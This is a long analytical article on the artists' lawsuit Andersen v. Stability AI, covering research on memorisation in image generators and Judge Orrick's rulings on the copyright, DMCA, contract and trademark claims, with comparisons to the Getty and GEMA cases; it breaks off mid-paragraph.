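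One test for memorisation covered 61 pictures from MemBench, a collection of prompts already known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It confirmed 36 of the 61 when judged by the typical image from each prompt, and about 46 when judged by the closest. Because the collection consisted of suspected copies, neither figure measures the share of all training pictures that the model memorised. Most of the copying was of layout. Only 39 of 1,826 generated images matched a training picture nearly pixel for pixel, and those 39 reproduced five pictures.

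The result relevant to Runway is for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version the artists link to the company. The test confirmed 35 of the 61 pictures in that version, 32 of which were also confirmed in version 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi note that version 1.5 continued the earlier version's training, so it may have inherited the memorised pictures with the weights. Their result therefore cannot show that Runway's training caused the memorisation.

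### Why duplicates matter

The Stable Diffusion developers at CompVis acknowledged that they had taken no additional measures to remove duplicates and had seen "some degree of memorization" of duplicated pictures. Webster reports that nearly a third of the English part of LAION-5B consists of near-duplicates, and that about 500 million of its files are identical to another file.

A picture that appears a hundred times in the training data pulls the weights in the same direction a hundred times, and storing its details starts to reduce the average error noticeably. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted had appeared at least 100 times, although their search favoured duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues found that the closest matches had 34 duplicates on average, compared with about 12 for a random picture in the same collection.

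Small models trained from scratch show the effect of repetition more directly. Majhi and Bagchi trained several on thumbnail photographs, varying the number of photographs but keeping the number of training steps the same, and generated 500 images from each model.

| Pictures in the training set | Copies among 500 generated images |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
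| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

When the training set is smaller, each picture is repeated more often. Training the 1,000-picture model for three times as long raised the number of copies from 2 to 24. These models are far smaller than Stable Diffusion, so the point at which they stop copying does not apply to it. But the pattern helps explain how a model can learn from billions of pictures and still memorise a few, because training on a heavily repeated picture resembles training on a much smaller set.

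Most heavily duplicated pictures were not reproduced, so repetition alone is not enough for a generator to copy a picture. Captions also matter, since Webster found that exact copies more often came from pictures whose duplicates shared the same caption. A caption that belongs to many different pictures is a poor way to retrieve any one of them, and such captions are common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examined a sample of LAION-400M, the smaller collection that the artists say Midjourney used, and found "Patent Drawing" 10,027 times.

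For the artists in *Andersen*, this suggests that a model is more likely to memorise a comic reposted on hundreds of websites than a painting that appeared on one portfolio page. The counts above do not identify any work by the eight plaintiffs.

### Whether newer models copy less

Exact copying seems to have become rarer. Stable Diffusion 2's developers removed duplicates before training, and Webster, using captions from the training data, extracted exact copies of 4 matching pictures from it, compared with 71 from version 1. But removing duplicates may not be the only reason. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the problem to how version 1 fills the unused space after a short prompt. Version 1 repeats nearly the same summary of the prompt many times, which makes it more likely to reproduce a memorised picture. Version 2.1 no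 longer does this.

By contrast, *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests for image models, rated later Stable Diffusion models as worse for memorisation, with version 2 the worst of all the models it covered. The two results may be compatible, because *MMDT* found much stronger memorisation of concepts than of exact pixels. For example, six open-source models reproduced the Getty Images watermark, which appears on a huge number of different photographs. A model can stop reproducing whole pictures and still reproduce a mark or an arrangement that many of them share.

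Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, looked for such arrangements using prompts that an ordinary user might type. They combined 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt" and "shower curtain", with simple descriptions like "floral" or "blue". Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 67 templates, some of which included real people who had modelled the clothes. They then tried 35 short prompts that contained these product phrases and that real users had typed into Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Fifteen produced template copies in version 1.4. But fewer than 0.2% of the 7.13 million Midjourney prompts they searched contained these phrases.

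Yarkoni and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, Midjourney v6.1 and Flux, a model from outside the case, with phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three still produced some copies, though fewer than older models did. The researchers show examples but give no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even the better-documented newer models lack a good test set. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that verified examples of memorised pictures remain scarce for SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, so some had to be created for its experiments by training the model further on 51 known pictures.

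With Midjourney, there is also the more basic problem of showing which pictures the company trained on. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) tested version 6 by giving it a picture to start from and measuring how much the result differed from that picture. The results were closer to the starting picture when it had been in the training data than when it was a similar picture that had not. Such a test can support a claim that Midjourney trained on a picture, but it does not show that the model would reproduce the picture from a text prompt alone.

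### What reduces copying

Removing duplicate pictures before training reduces copying but does not eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues did this with a small model, the number of training pictures it reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect in models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication. Template pictures are harder to remove, because a program that looks for duplicates may not match two pictures of the same room if the carpet is red in one and blue in the other. A stricter method adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any one picture, but training failed when Nasr and colleagues tried it.

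*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that companies that build on someone else's model cannot easily go back and change its training data, but they can change what happens when a user enters a prompt. Majhi and Bagchi tested several such methods on the 36 pictures they had confirmed in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Adding random words to the prompt left 11 that the test could still confirm, and reducing the influence of particular words left 6. Adjusting the numerical form of the prompt left none, but some of the resulting images still passed the older similarity test, so occasional copies remained. Another method was much less effective against template copies. When Yarkoni and colleagues applied it, the number of their product phrases that produced a copy fell from 28 to 22.

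These changes at the prompt stage can make a user less likely to receive a copy, which matters for claims about a generator's output. They do not alter the weights, so they do not remove a memorised picture from the model.

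## The copyright claims the judge let through

Judge Orrick has ruled twice on which copyright claims in *Andersen* could go ahead. In October 2023 he allowed only the claim that Stability AI copied pictures to train Stable Diffusion. In August 2024, after the artists rewrote their complaint, he allowed copyright claims against all four companies to continue. He has not decided whether the law treats a trained model as a copy of the pictures it has memorised. Whether memorisation matters in the case depends partly on that question.

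Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, so Orrick asked only whether the artists' allegations, if true, made a violation of the law plausible. Plausibility requires more than a bare possibility but far less than proof. He did not examine a model or hear from an expert, and the artists still have to prove every claim that survived.

### Why most of the first complaint failed

The original complaint made much the same accusations against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, including copying, stripping ownership details from pictures, misusing artists' names and competing unfairly. In the *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Orrick called the complaint "defective in numerous respects". The artists had repeatedly blamed "defendants" as a group without saying what each company had done.

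Two of the three original artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, could not pursue copyright claims because they had not registered their images with the Copyright Office. Their lawyer confirmed at a hearing in July 2023 that neither was making such a claim. Sarah Andersen had said that more than 200 of her works were in the training data, but she could continue her claim only over the 16 collections she had registered.

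The companies also wanted Andersen to list the registered works she believed they had used. Instead, she had searched for her name on Have I Been Trained, a website for finding pictures in training data, and said the results included some of her registered works. Orrick accepted this for the time being. LAION had gathered five billion images, so he thought it plausible that they included all of Andersen's registered work that was online.

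That inference was generous, since Stable Diffusion's developers trained only on selections from LAION's index. Orrick left the companies free to challenge it in discovery, and the artists will need better evidence than a name search to prove that their works were used in training.

The training claim against Stability AI survived. The company denied the accusation but accepted that the court could not yet decide who was right, and it did not argue that the artists had failed to allege anything the claim required. Orrick also declined to strike out a request for a formal declaration that the companies had broken the law, but that request depended on the other claims.

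The same claim failed against the other two companies because the artists alleged too few facts. They described DeviantArt's website as a major source of training pictures, but that did not mean DeviantArt had copied the pictures. They had little more against Midjourney than its chief executive's remark that the company trained on "a big scrape of the internet". Orrick could not tell whether the artists were accusing Midjourney of training its own model, using Stable Diffusion, or both.

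To extend their claims to companies that had not trained any model, the artists argued that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of its training pictures. The companies answered that five billion pictures could not fit inside the program, and that the complaint itself described training as capturing concepts mathematically. Orrick told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the idea with facts. He suggested that their case might be stronger if users could make new works by typing Andersen's name, and the artists later added such examples.

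The artists' broadest argument was that every image the programs produced was an infringing derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, such as a film based on a novel. Orrick found it implausible that every training picture was under copyright, or that every output drew on copyrighted pictures. He also doubted that such a claim could succeed unless the output resembled the original, and the artists had conceded that close matches were unlikely. The copyright claims he considered in 2024 no longer relied on this argument.

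### What changed in August 2024

The rewritten complaint described each company's conduct separately and set out four theories of infringement. The table shows the status of each theory after the 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Theory | What the artists allege | Companies it covers | What the artists still have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copies | The company copied pictures to train a model | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | The company used their registered works |
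| Model theory | The trained model is itself a copy | All four | The model contains protected parts of their works |
| Distribution theory | Supplying the model supplies their works | Runway and Midjourney; for Stability AI it overlaps with inducement | The model contains their works and the company distributed it |
| Induced infringement | The company encouraged others to infringe | Stability AI, Runway | Others infringed and the company intended it |

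Registration still limits which artists can sue over which works. Six artists had registered works in LAION-5B before the case began: Andersen, Jingna Zhang, Gerald Brom, Gregory Manchess, Julia Kaye and Adam Ellis. Ortiz returned with an individual copyright claim against Runway, which was not yet a defendant when Orrick dismissed the earlier copyright claims. Grzegorz Rutkowski was not among the six, but he had trademark claims against Midjourney.

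Midjourney argued that several of Andersen's and Kaye's registrations covered compilations, in which copyright extends only to the new material, and that two of Brom's three covered text but no artwork. Orrick did not need to settle this, because each artist suing over registered work had at least one registration that looked valid. He also let the artists use unregistered pictures as evidence of how the generators work.

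### Copies made for training

The training claim is the simplest of the four, and it does not depend on what a finished model retains. The artists say Stability AI copied their works to train models including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL 1.0, and that Runway did the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They accuse Midjourney of training its early models, including version 1, on LAION-400M and later ones, including version 5.2, on LAION-5B.

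Midjourney asked Orrick to dismiss this claim in 2024, but Stability AI and Runway did not. It argued that each artist had to name the registered works Midjourney had used. It also objected to examples in which the artists had typed their own names into its generator and obtained pictures similar to their work. It said those results could just as easily come from unregistered works, or from features such as style that copyright does not protect.

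Orrick decided that the artists did not need to name every work at this stage, because the datasets were so large and outsiders could see so little of the companies' products. He treated the examples as support for the allegation that Midjourney had trained on the artists' work, but did not decide whether any of the images infringed.

Midjourney's objection to the examples will matter more once the case depends on evidence, because a picture in Brom's style is weak proof that Midjourney copied a particular registered painting of his. The training data could provide much stronger proof, and by January 2026 Midjourney had reported handing over most of the relevant data. If the artists find their registered works there, the main question left on this claim will be whether the copying was fair use.

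### The trained model as a copy

Under the model theory, a company can infringe by making or copying the finished model, even if it never handled a training picture. The artists argue that Stable Diffusion is both an infringing copy of their works and a derivative work, because training turned their pictures into another form. This theory kept DeviantArt in the case, since its DreamUp application runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

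The companies denied that the model contained the works. Runway said the artists needed to identify outputs substantially similar to their own pictures. DeviantArt pointed to the 109 near-copies found in the best-known extraction experiment. It argued that if so few of the most duplicated pictures could be extracted, the artists could not plausibly claim that the model contained theirs.

The artists contested what the experiment implied, and Orrick refused to settle that scientific dispute at that stage. He therefore would not dismiss the claim based on DeviantArt's reading of the experiment. He also declined Runway's request to consider the full text of three research papers that the complaint cited.

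He then rejected the idea that a model cannot be a copy because it holds numbers. A film on videotape is still a film, even though nobody can see the pictures by looking at the tape. By the same reasoning, he wrote, storing a work as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" was no obstacle at this stage. The analogy addresses the form of storage, but a videotape plays the same film every time, while Stable Diffusion reproduces only a small share of the pictures on which researchers have tested it.

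The artists' allegation went much further than the research. They said that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce protected parts of every registered work they had identified in LAION-5B. They inferred this from the extraction experiment and from images that Runway's version 1.5 produced when prompted with the artists' names or pictures. But the experiment recovered a small number of heavily repeated pictures, and when the prompt is itself a picture, a similar result may come more from that picture than from anything the model retained.

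An artist will probably need evidence about particular works of their own to succeed on this theory. Showing that the model memorised somebody else's photograph would prove that it can hold a copy, but not that it holds a copy of a painting by Manchess. When dismissing another claim, Orrick noted that the complaint's examples did not include an output identical to any plaintiff's work.

The defendants also relied on a November 2023 ruling in the book authors' case against Meta, in which Judge Chhabria rejected a claim that Meta's language models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books. Orrick replied that image generators, and the artists' allegations about them, were materially different. He added that the artists might still have to show substantial similarity, depending on the evidence about how the products work. On the claim against DeviantArt, he did not decide whether the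 model could count as a derivative work, because the allegation that it contained copies was enough to let the claim proceed.

Barry Sookman, a lawyer who analysed the decision, said Orrick let the DeviantArt claim continue without "any precise analysis of the issues". That criticism is fair. Orrick explained why the artists could seek evidence about the model, but gave little guidance on how much of a picture a model must retain, or how easily someone must be able to extract it, before the model counts as a copy.

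### How courts in London and Munich answered a similar question

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which also concerned Stable Diffusion, on 4 November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The withdrawal therefore has little bearing on whether training in the United States is lawful.

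Getty's remaining copyright claim was about bringing the finished model into the UK and distributing it there. British law forbids dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. According to the law firm CMS, the court accepted that an AI model could be an article even though it is not a physical object. But the court held that Stable Diffusion contained no infringing copies of Getty's works, so the claim failed.

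The decision helps the companies in *Andersen*, because a court found no copies in the model after a full trial. But it does not bind Orrick, and Getty's argument differed from that of the American artists, who say their works remain in the model. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), Getty argued that making the model would have been infringement if Stability AI had done it in the UK. On that view, the model can be an "infringing copy" because of how the company made it, whether or not it still contains any photographs.

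Getty has appealed. The trial judge gave permission in a later High Court of England and Wales ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, because the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and raised a new and important point about AI models. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against its limited defeat on trademarks, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* noted that the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026.

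Even a win for Getty might do little for the artists. The Court of Appeal could rule for Getty by holding that British law does not require a copy to remain in the model, and the American model theory does not rely on that point.

A German court came closer to accepting the artists' view a week after the London judgment. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics and that this was copying under German law, even though the models stored them only as numerical parameters. Simple prompts had produced recognisable lyrics, which the court took as evidence that the models contained them.

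The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because GEMA could point to particular lyrics and show a model reproducing them, while Getty did not base its claim on photographs still inside the model. The Munich decision therefore supports the model theory's legal claim that numbers can amount to a copy. It also shows that the artists will need evidence of a model reproducing their particular works, which the published experiments do not supply.

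### Distributing the model

The artists argue that Runway distributed their pictures when it put Stable Diffusion 1.5 on popular coding websites. Runway denied that the model contained those pictures. Orrick let the theory continue for the same reasons as the model theory, since both depend on whether the pictures are "contained, in some manner" in Stable Diffusion.

Distribution is a separate act, so it could add to a company's liability if the model theory succeeds. But if the model contains none of the artists' protected work, a company does not distribute that work by giving the model away. Orrick said the artists might eventually have to choose between overlapping theories, and he left that question for summary judgment.

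The theory fits Runway better than Midjourney. Anyone could download version 1.5 and keep it, but Midjourney's customers normally use its generator through a website or Discord and receive only the finished images. Orrick raised the same problem with DeviantArt in 2023, when he found no plausible facts showing that people who used DreamUp received Stable Diffusion itself. In a 2024 footnote, he let the distribution theory continue against Midjourney without discussing how its customers get a copy of the model.

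### Encouraging others to infringe

Induced infringement makes a company responsible for what other people do, if it set out to encourage them to infringe. The artists bring this claim against Stability AI and Runway for giving away their models. It has two versions:

- Downloading or using the model is infringement, because the model contains the artists' works.
- Users infringe when they make images that copy those works, and the companies encouraged them to do it.

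Stability AI argued that the artists had shown no intent to promote infringement. It relied on *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software in which the Supreme Court looked for a "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement". The artists' main evidence was a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the model's two-gigabyte file could "recreate" any of its training images. Stability AI called this an isolated choice of word and pointed out that people can use Stable Diffusion to make pictures that copy nobody's work.

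In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that some buyers used to infringe copyright, because the recorders also had many lawful uses. Orrick thought the artists had alleged more than this, since they said Stable Diffusion depended on copyrighted works and by its nature called up protected parts of them. If that was true, he could plausibly infer that Stability AI had built it to make infringement easier. Stability AI said any reproduction of a training picture was a glitch, and Orrick left for later whether it was a glitch or by design.

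Runway had an additional defence because the remarks in the complaint came from Stability AI's executives, not its own. Orrick still let the claim continue, relying on allegations that Runway had helped train the model, knew that the model used the training pictures, and encouraged people to download it and buy products that included it.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about whether an internet provider was liable for its customers' music piracy. The ruling requires proof of intent and does not oblige platforms to check everything they host in advance, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). *Cox* leaves Orrick's 2024 ruling in place but makes the inducement claims harder to prove.

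*Cox* may help Runway more than Stability AI. Orrick kept Runway in the case largely because of what it knew and how widely it offered the model, which may not be enough to prove that it wanted users to infringe. The artists have a little more evidence against Stability AI, because they can argue that Mostaque was advertising the ability to recreate pictures. But one remark is weak evidence of a plan to encourage infringement, especially since the claim that the file could recreate "any" training picture appears to be false.

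The version of the claim based on downloads may fare better after *Cox*, because both companies plainly wanted people to download their models. The companies can answer that they never intended infringement because they did not believe the models contained anyone's pictures. If the artists cannot prove the model theory, this version fails regardless of what the companies intended.

*Cox* matters much less to the other three theories because they concern each company's own copying or distribution, which can infringe even if the company didn't intend it to. Disney and Universal also claim that Midjourney is liable for its users' infringement, so the court in Los Angeles may have to apply *Cox* to an image generator before Orrick does.

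### The claims that ended

In 2024 Orrick permanently dismissed the claims over copyright management information, the details that identify a work and its owner, such as a title, signature or watermark. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing these details, or supplying false ones, to help infringement. The artists said that training stripped the details from their pictures, and that Stability AI gave false information by claiming copyright in its models.

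The argument about false information failed because Stability AI's licence claimed rights only in its own software. Orrick thought nobody reading it would believe the company was claiming to own the artists' pictures. On the argument about removal, he followed Judge Jon Tigar, who had ruled in the GitHub Copilot lawsuit that the law applies only when the copy with the details removed is identical to the original work. The artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. Orrick acknowledged that the point was unsettled and that a federal court in Texas had disagreed.

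A month later Tigar sent the question to the Ninth Circuit. The artists left their claims in their second amended complaint to preserve them in case the appeals court rejected the rule, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint* (2024) reported. But Orrick had already dismissed those claims, and keeping them conflicted with his order.

The two sides then reached a compromise, which Mondaq's *Andersen plaintiffs strategically dismiss 1202(b) claims pending interlocutory appeal in GitHub case* describes. In late 2024, the artists filed a notice (ECF No. 241) voluntarily dismissing all their DMCA claims. In return, the companies agreed that if the artists later asked Orrick to reconsider, the companies would not object that the claims were missing from the complaint.

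The Ninth Circuit heard the Copilot appeal on 11 February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, and had not ruled by May. If the court rejects Tigar's rule, the artists could ask Orrick to revive the claims about removed details, although the companies could still oppose those claims on other grounds. Reviving them would matter most to artists without registered works, because all ten plaintiffs had brought the DMCA claims, including those without registrations.

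The contract claim concerned DeviantArt's terms of service, which let the company use members' art for the "sole purpose" of making it available through the site. The artists said that building DreamUp on Stable Diffusion went beyond that permission. Orrick disagreed, because the artists admitted that DeviantArt had not helped collect the pictures or train the model. DeviantArt's terms did not stop it from using someone else's program, even one whose makers had taken pictures from its site. He permanently dismissed the claim, along with a related argument that DeviantArt had acted in bad faith by competing with its members.

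The artists also argued that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by using their work. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect the same rights, and Orrick found that it overrode this one. The artists tried to recast it as a claim about the companies profiting from their reputations and artistic identities, but they had not alleged that in their complaint. Orrick gave them one more chance to write a claim that went beyond copyright, but they dropped the claim from their second amended complaint.

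### What the artists added in 2026

On 12 January 2026 the artists asked Orrick for permission to file a third amended complaint. It included new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt and revised definitions of the proposed classes, according to the next day's *Joint Case Management Statement*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026) reported that the additions included an allegation that DeviantArt had used registered works by Zhang.

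The allegation about Zhang could greatly weaken DeviantArt's position. Until then, DeviantArt's best argument had been that it only used a model other companies had trained. If the artists prove that DeviantArt itself copied Zhang's pictures, they could win a claim against it even if Stable Diffusion contains none of their work.

The change may widen the range of training data in dispute for Midjourney. In June 2025 Magistrate Judge Cisneros refused to make the company hand over datasets that did not come from LAION, ruling that they were not relevant to the copyright claims as then written. The new complaint covers more datasets and more of the companies' "product pipelines", according to MLex, so it may give the artists a better argument for obtaining Midjourney's non-LAION datasets.

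The artists filed the new complaint in late February. By then they needed either the companies' consent or the judge's permission, and presumably had one of them. The companies had told Orrick in January that they would respond to the complaint under the usual rules, and their part of the joint statement didn't object to the amendment itself. Chat GPT Is Eating the World has since reported several disputes over evidence, but no ruling on whether the new allegations are plausible.

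## The claims over artists' names and styles against Midjourney

Copyright does not protect a style, so an image generator does not infringe Julia Kaye's copyright merely by producing a new comic strip in her style. The artists challenged the use of their names and styles under the Lanham Act, a trademark law that forbids misleading people about who made, sponsored or approved a product.

Kaye, Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski bring two Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. In the false endorsement claim, they say Midjourney used their names in a way that implied they supported its generator. In the trade dress claim, they say Midjourney profits when its users imitate the distinctive overall look of their work.

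These claims replaced earlier ones under the right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their names. Orrick rejected the earlier claims in October 2023 because the complaint gave no facts showing that any company had used one of the three original artists' names to sell its generator. *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, an article by Midjourney's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, explains this ruling.

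The new claims do not require a copyright registration, and a ruling that training was fair use would not end them. By the end of 2024, they were the only claims Ortiz and Rutkowski still had against Midjourney.

### The list of names

In February 2022, around the release of Midjourney's first version, chief executive David Holz told users on the company's Discord server about a new style feature. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes him as writing that "we were very liberal in building out the dictionary" and that it was mostly artists' names, about 4,000 of them. He then posted a link to a spreadsheet called "Midjourney Style List", whose "Artists" tab held more than 4,700 names. The list was still online when the artists filed that complaint in November 2023.

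The artists say Midjourney also promoted artists' names elsewhere. Its online tips advised users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style" and suggested asking for a temple by Greg Rutkowski and Ross Tran. Midjourney deleted those pages two weeks after the artists sued. Its Showcase, a gallery for subscribers, displayed images users had made by typing artists' names, and its printed magazine published selected images with their prompts.

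The evidence differs a good deal from one artist to another:

| Artist | Name list | Prompt tips | Showcase | Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen | yes | not alleged | yes | not alleged |
| Brom | yes | not alleged | yes | yes |
| Rutkowski | yes | yes | not alleged | yes |
| Kaye | yes | not alleged | not alleged | not alleged |
| Ortiz | yes | not alleged | not alleged | not alleged |

In the 2023 complaint, Kaye and Ortiz therefore relied on the list alone, and a list of 4,700 names is weak evidence that any particular person on it had agreed to be included.

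### False endorsement

To win this claim, an artist must own a protectable interest in the name and show that Midjourney's use of it was likely to confuse consumers. A personal name can count as a trademark. The artists say their names are well known among people who buy art, and that Midjourney used them for that reason. This is more plausible for Rutkowski, whom the company singled out in its tips, than for an artist named only in the spreadsheet.

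The test for confusion is whether a reasonably careful consumer would probably think the artist had approved the generator or was connected with it. The artists argued in their 2024 brief, *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Midjourney’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ FAC*, that they do not have to prove that Midjourney meant to confuse anyone or that anyone was actually confused.

Midjourney's best answer is that the list accurately showed users which names the generator recognised, and that naming a style is not a claim that the artist approves. The company also pointed to a message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", the latter a fantasy card game. Anyone who read that message would have had little reason to think the artists had agreed to be listed.

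The artists replied that the issue is whether they consented, not whether the generator could do what the list implied. This answers only part of the objection, because using a name without permission is false endorsement only if consumers are also likely to believe that the person gave permission.

Midjourney raised two further defences. One was nominative fair use, a trademark rule, separate from fair use in copyright, that lets a business use someone's name to refer to that person as long as it does not suggest endorsement. This defence adds little to the dispute, because the claim itself largely depends on whether Midjourney suggested that the artists endorsed it.

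Midjourney also relied on the First Amendment, which protects the use of a name in an expressive work, such as a film or video game, unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source. The artists answered that Midjourney was advertising a product. They have the stronger argument about the prompt tips, since instructions for using a commercial program are not much like a film. It is less clear who has the stronger argument about the images in the Showcase.

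Orrick let the claim continue in August 2024. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he declined to use Holz's other messages against the artists because the two sides disagreed about what the conversation meant. He also left open whether promoting a tool that other people use to make art is itself expressive. He wrote that even if the list was not enough, the artists had also alleged that Midjourney used their names in the Showcase. But the complaint's allegation about the Showcase named only Andersen and Brom, so this reason gives little support to the other three artists' claims.

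The claim so far lacks evidence about Midjourney's customers. A survey asking what they understood from the list or the Showcase would be more useful than further argument about Holz's messages.

### The look that Julia Kaye claims

Trade dress often means packaging, a restaurant's decoration or a product's design, but the artists apply the term to the appearance of their art. Kaye claims as her trade dress three-panel black-and-white comics, "loosely inked with a thin fixed-width pen", that each show a small scene from her life.

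Kaye's is the most specific of the five descriptions. Rutkowski's, "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", would fit many painters. Kaye has to show that her combination of elements is distinctive, that it is not functional, and that imitations are likely to confuse people. Because courts look at the combination as a whole, she does not have to show that she invented three-panel comics or thin ink lines.

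The artists say their styles are inherently distinctive and have also acquired "secondary meaning", which means that buyers connect the look with one source. Kaye will probably need to prove secondary meaning, because the Supreme Court held in *Wal-Mart v. Samara Brothers* (2000) that a product's design cannot be inherently distinctive, and the look of a comic seems closer to product design than to packaging.

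Courts accept evidence of secondary meaning such as surveys, sales, advertising, how long and how exclusively the seller has used the look, and deliberate copying by the defendant. For Kaye, the practical test is whether many readers would recognise an unsigned strip as hers. The complaint asserted that they would but gave no figures.

The artists argued in their brief that Midjourney's ability to reproduce their trade dress proves that the trade dress is identifiable. But if typing Kaye's name produces a certain kind of drawing, the program has learned to connect the two, which doesn't prove that readers have.

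Under the functionality doctrine, trademark law does not let one seller control a feature that competitors need. The Ninth Circuit considers whether the design has a practical advantage, whether alternatives exist, whether advertising promotes that advantage, and whether the design is simple or cheap to make. Cartoonists have many alternatives to Kaye's combination, which helps her. Midjourney could respond that black ink and a single thin pen are a quick, cheap way to draw a comic.

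A look can also be functional because people want it for its own sake. Midjourney cited cases about jewellery, wooden cut-outs and key rings to argue this. Orrick found them a poor fit and said the company had ignored the Ninth Circuit's test. The artists said the jewellery case and an older one about dinnerware concerned decoration on useful objects, whereas their art has no separate use.

That distinction is a problem for the artists, because their complaint described their styles as "desirable to customers". If people ask Midjourney for Kaye's style because they like loose black-and-white drawings, rather than because the look tells them who drew the comic, the argument about functionality becomes stronger.

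**Likely confusion.** Someone who types "Julia Kaye" into Midjourney knows that she did not draw the result. Confusion is more plausible among people who later see the picture without knowing how it was made. According to the complaint, Kelly McKernan, then a plaintiff, discovered that the top internet search result for McKernan's name was an image made with Midjourney. McKernan was not one of the five artists with Lanham Act claims, but the incident shows how an imitation could mislead someone looking for the artist.

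This part of the complaint cites Midjourney images that users can obtain with Andersen's and Brom's names but none with Kaye's, so she needs examples of her own. When Magistrate Judge Cisneros refused the artists access to more training data in June 2025, she noted that this claim would require comparing the artists' works with Midjourney's outputs (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, 2025).

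### Responsibility for what users make

Midjourney's customers choose the prompts, so the artists are trying to hold the company responsible for its users' imitations, which is called vicarious infringement. In trademark law, this requires that the company and the infringer have a real or apparent partnership, have authority to bind each other in business, or jointly own or control the infringing product.

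To show control, the artists say Midjourney built its generator around a CLIP model, a program that connects words with visual features, and encouraged people to type artists' names. They argue that users could not reproduce the artists' trade dress without CLIP. Midjourney replied that the artists had alleged no facts showing that it and its users jointly owned or controlled the images. Orrick thought the allegations about CLIP and the name list were enough for the claim to continue.

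Midjourney controls the program and runs the generator on its own service, so it has more say over the results than a company that sells a paintbrush. But the artists must also show that users infringed. The Lanham Act covers commercial uses that mislead people about goods or services, so a person who makes a comic in Kaye's style for private amusement may not have infringed. A user who sells prints that look like Kaye's work would be a much better example of infringement.

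### Whether trademark law can protect a style

Midjourney's most serious objection is that the trade dress claim would use trademark law to give artists protection that copyright law deliberately denies them. *McCarthy on Trademarks and Unfair Competition*, a leading legal treatise, says courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. Midjourney also cited *Leigh v. Warner Bros.*, a 1998 Georgia case in which the court rejected a photographer's trademark claim over a photograph, even if the photograph was an example of his "unique artistic style".

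The stakes are higher than in copyright because trade dress can last for as long as the look continues to identify its source, while copyright expires. A broad ruling for Rutkowski could therefore make it risky for other people to paint classical-looking fantasy scenes, whether or not they used AI.

The artists cited *Chihuly v. Kaindl*, a 2006 case in which a judge in Washington state refused to dismiss a glass artist's trade dress claim over several series of sculptures. The judge let the artist define the trade dress more exactly during discovery. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not that the artist could have won at trial.

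Orrick partly agreed with Midjourney's objection. He said the artists had no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" in general, and that some of their descriptions were vague and possibly too broad. But he considered those descriptions together with the sample images, the use of the artists' names, and the allegation that CLIP works as a "trade dress database". He thought earlier cases about style did not readily fit that combination, and he preferred to decide the question on a full record.

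Much of his reasoning rests on that description of CLIP, which he returned to when discussing the definition of the trade dress, functionality, secondary meaning and Midjourney's control over users' images. CLIP learns which visual features tend to go with which words, for "watercolour" as well as for "Julia Kaye", so "database" is a loose description of it. If the evidence confirms that Kaye's name reliably produces her usual features, this would help to prove imitation, but it would not make those features trade dress.

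### The dispute over defining the trade dress

Midjourney challenged the ruling on the descriptions by asking Orrick to clarify it. It quoted his 2015 ruling in *Arcsoft v. Cyberlink*, which requires a complaint to contain a "complete recitation of the concrete elements" of the trade dress, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies Midjourney’s motion for clarification of order* (2024).

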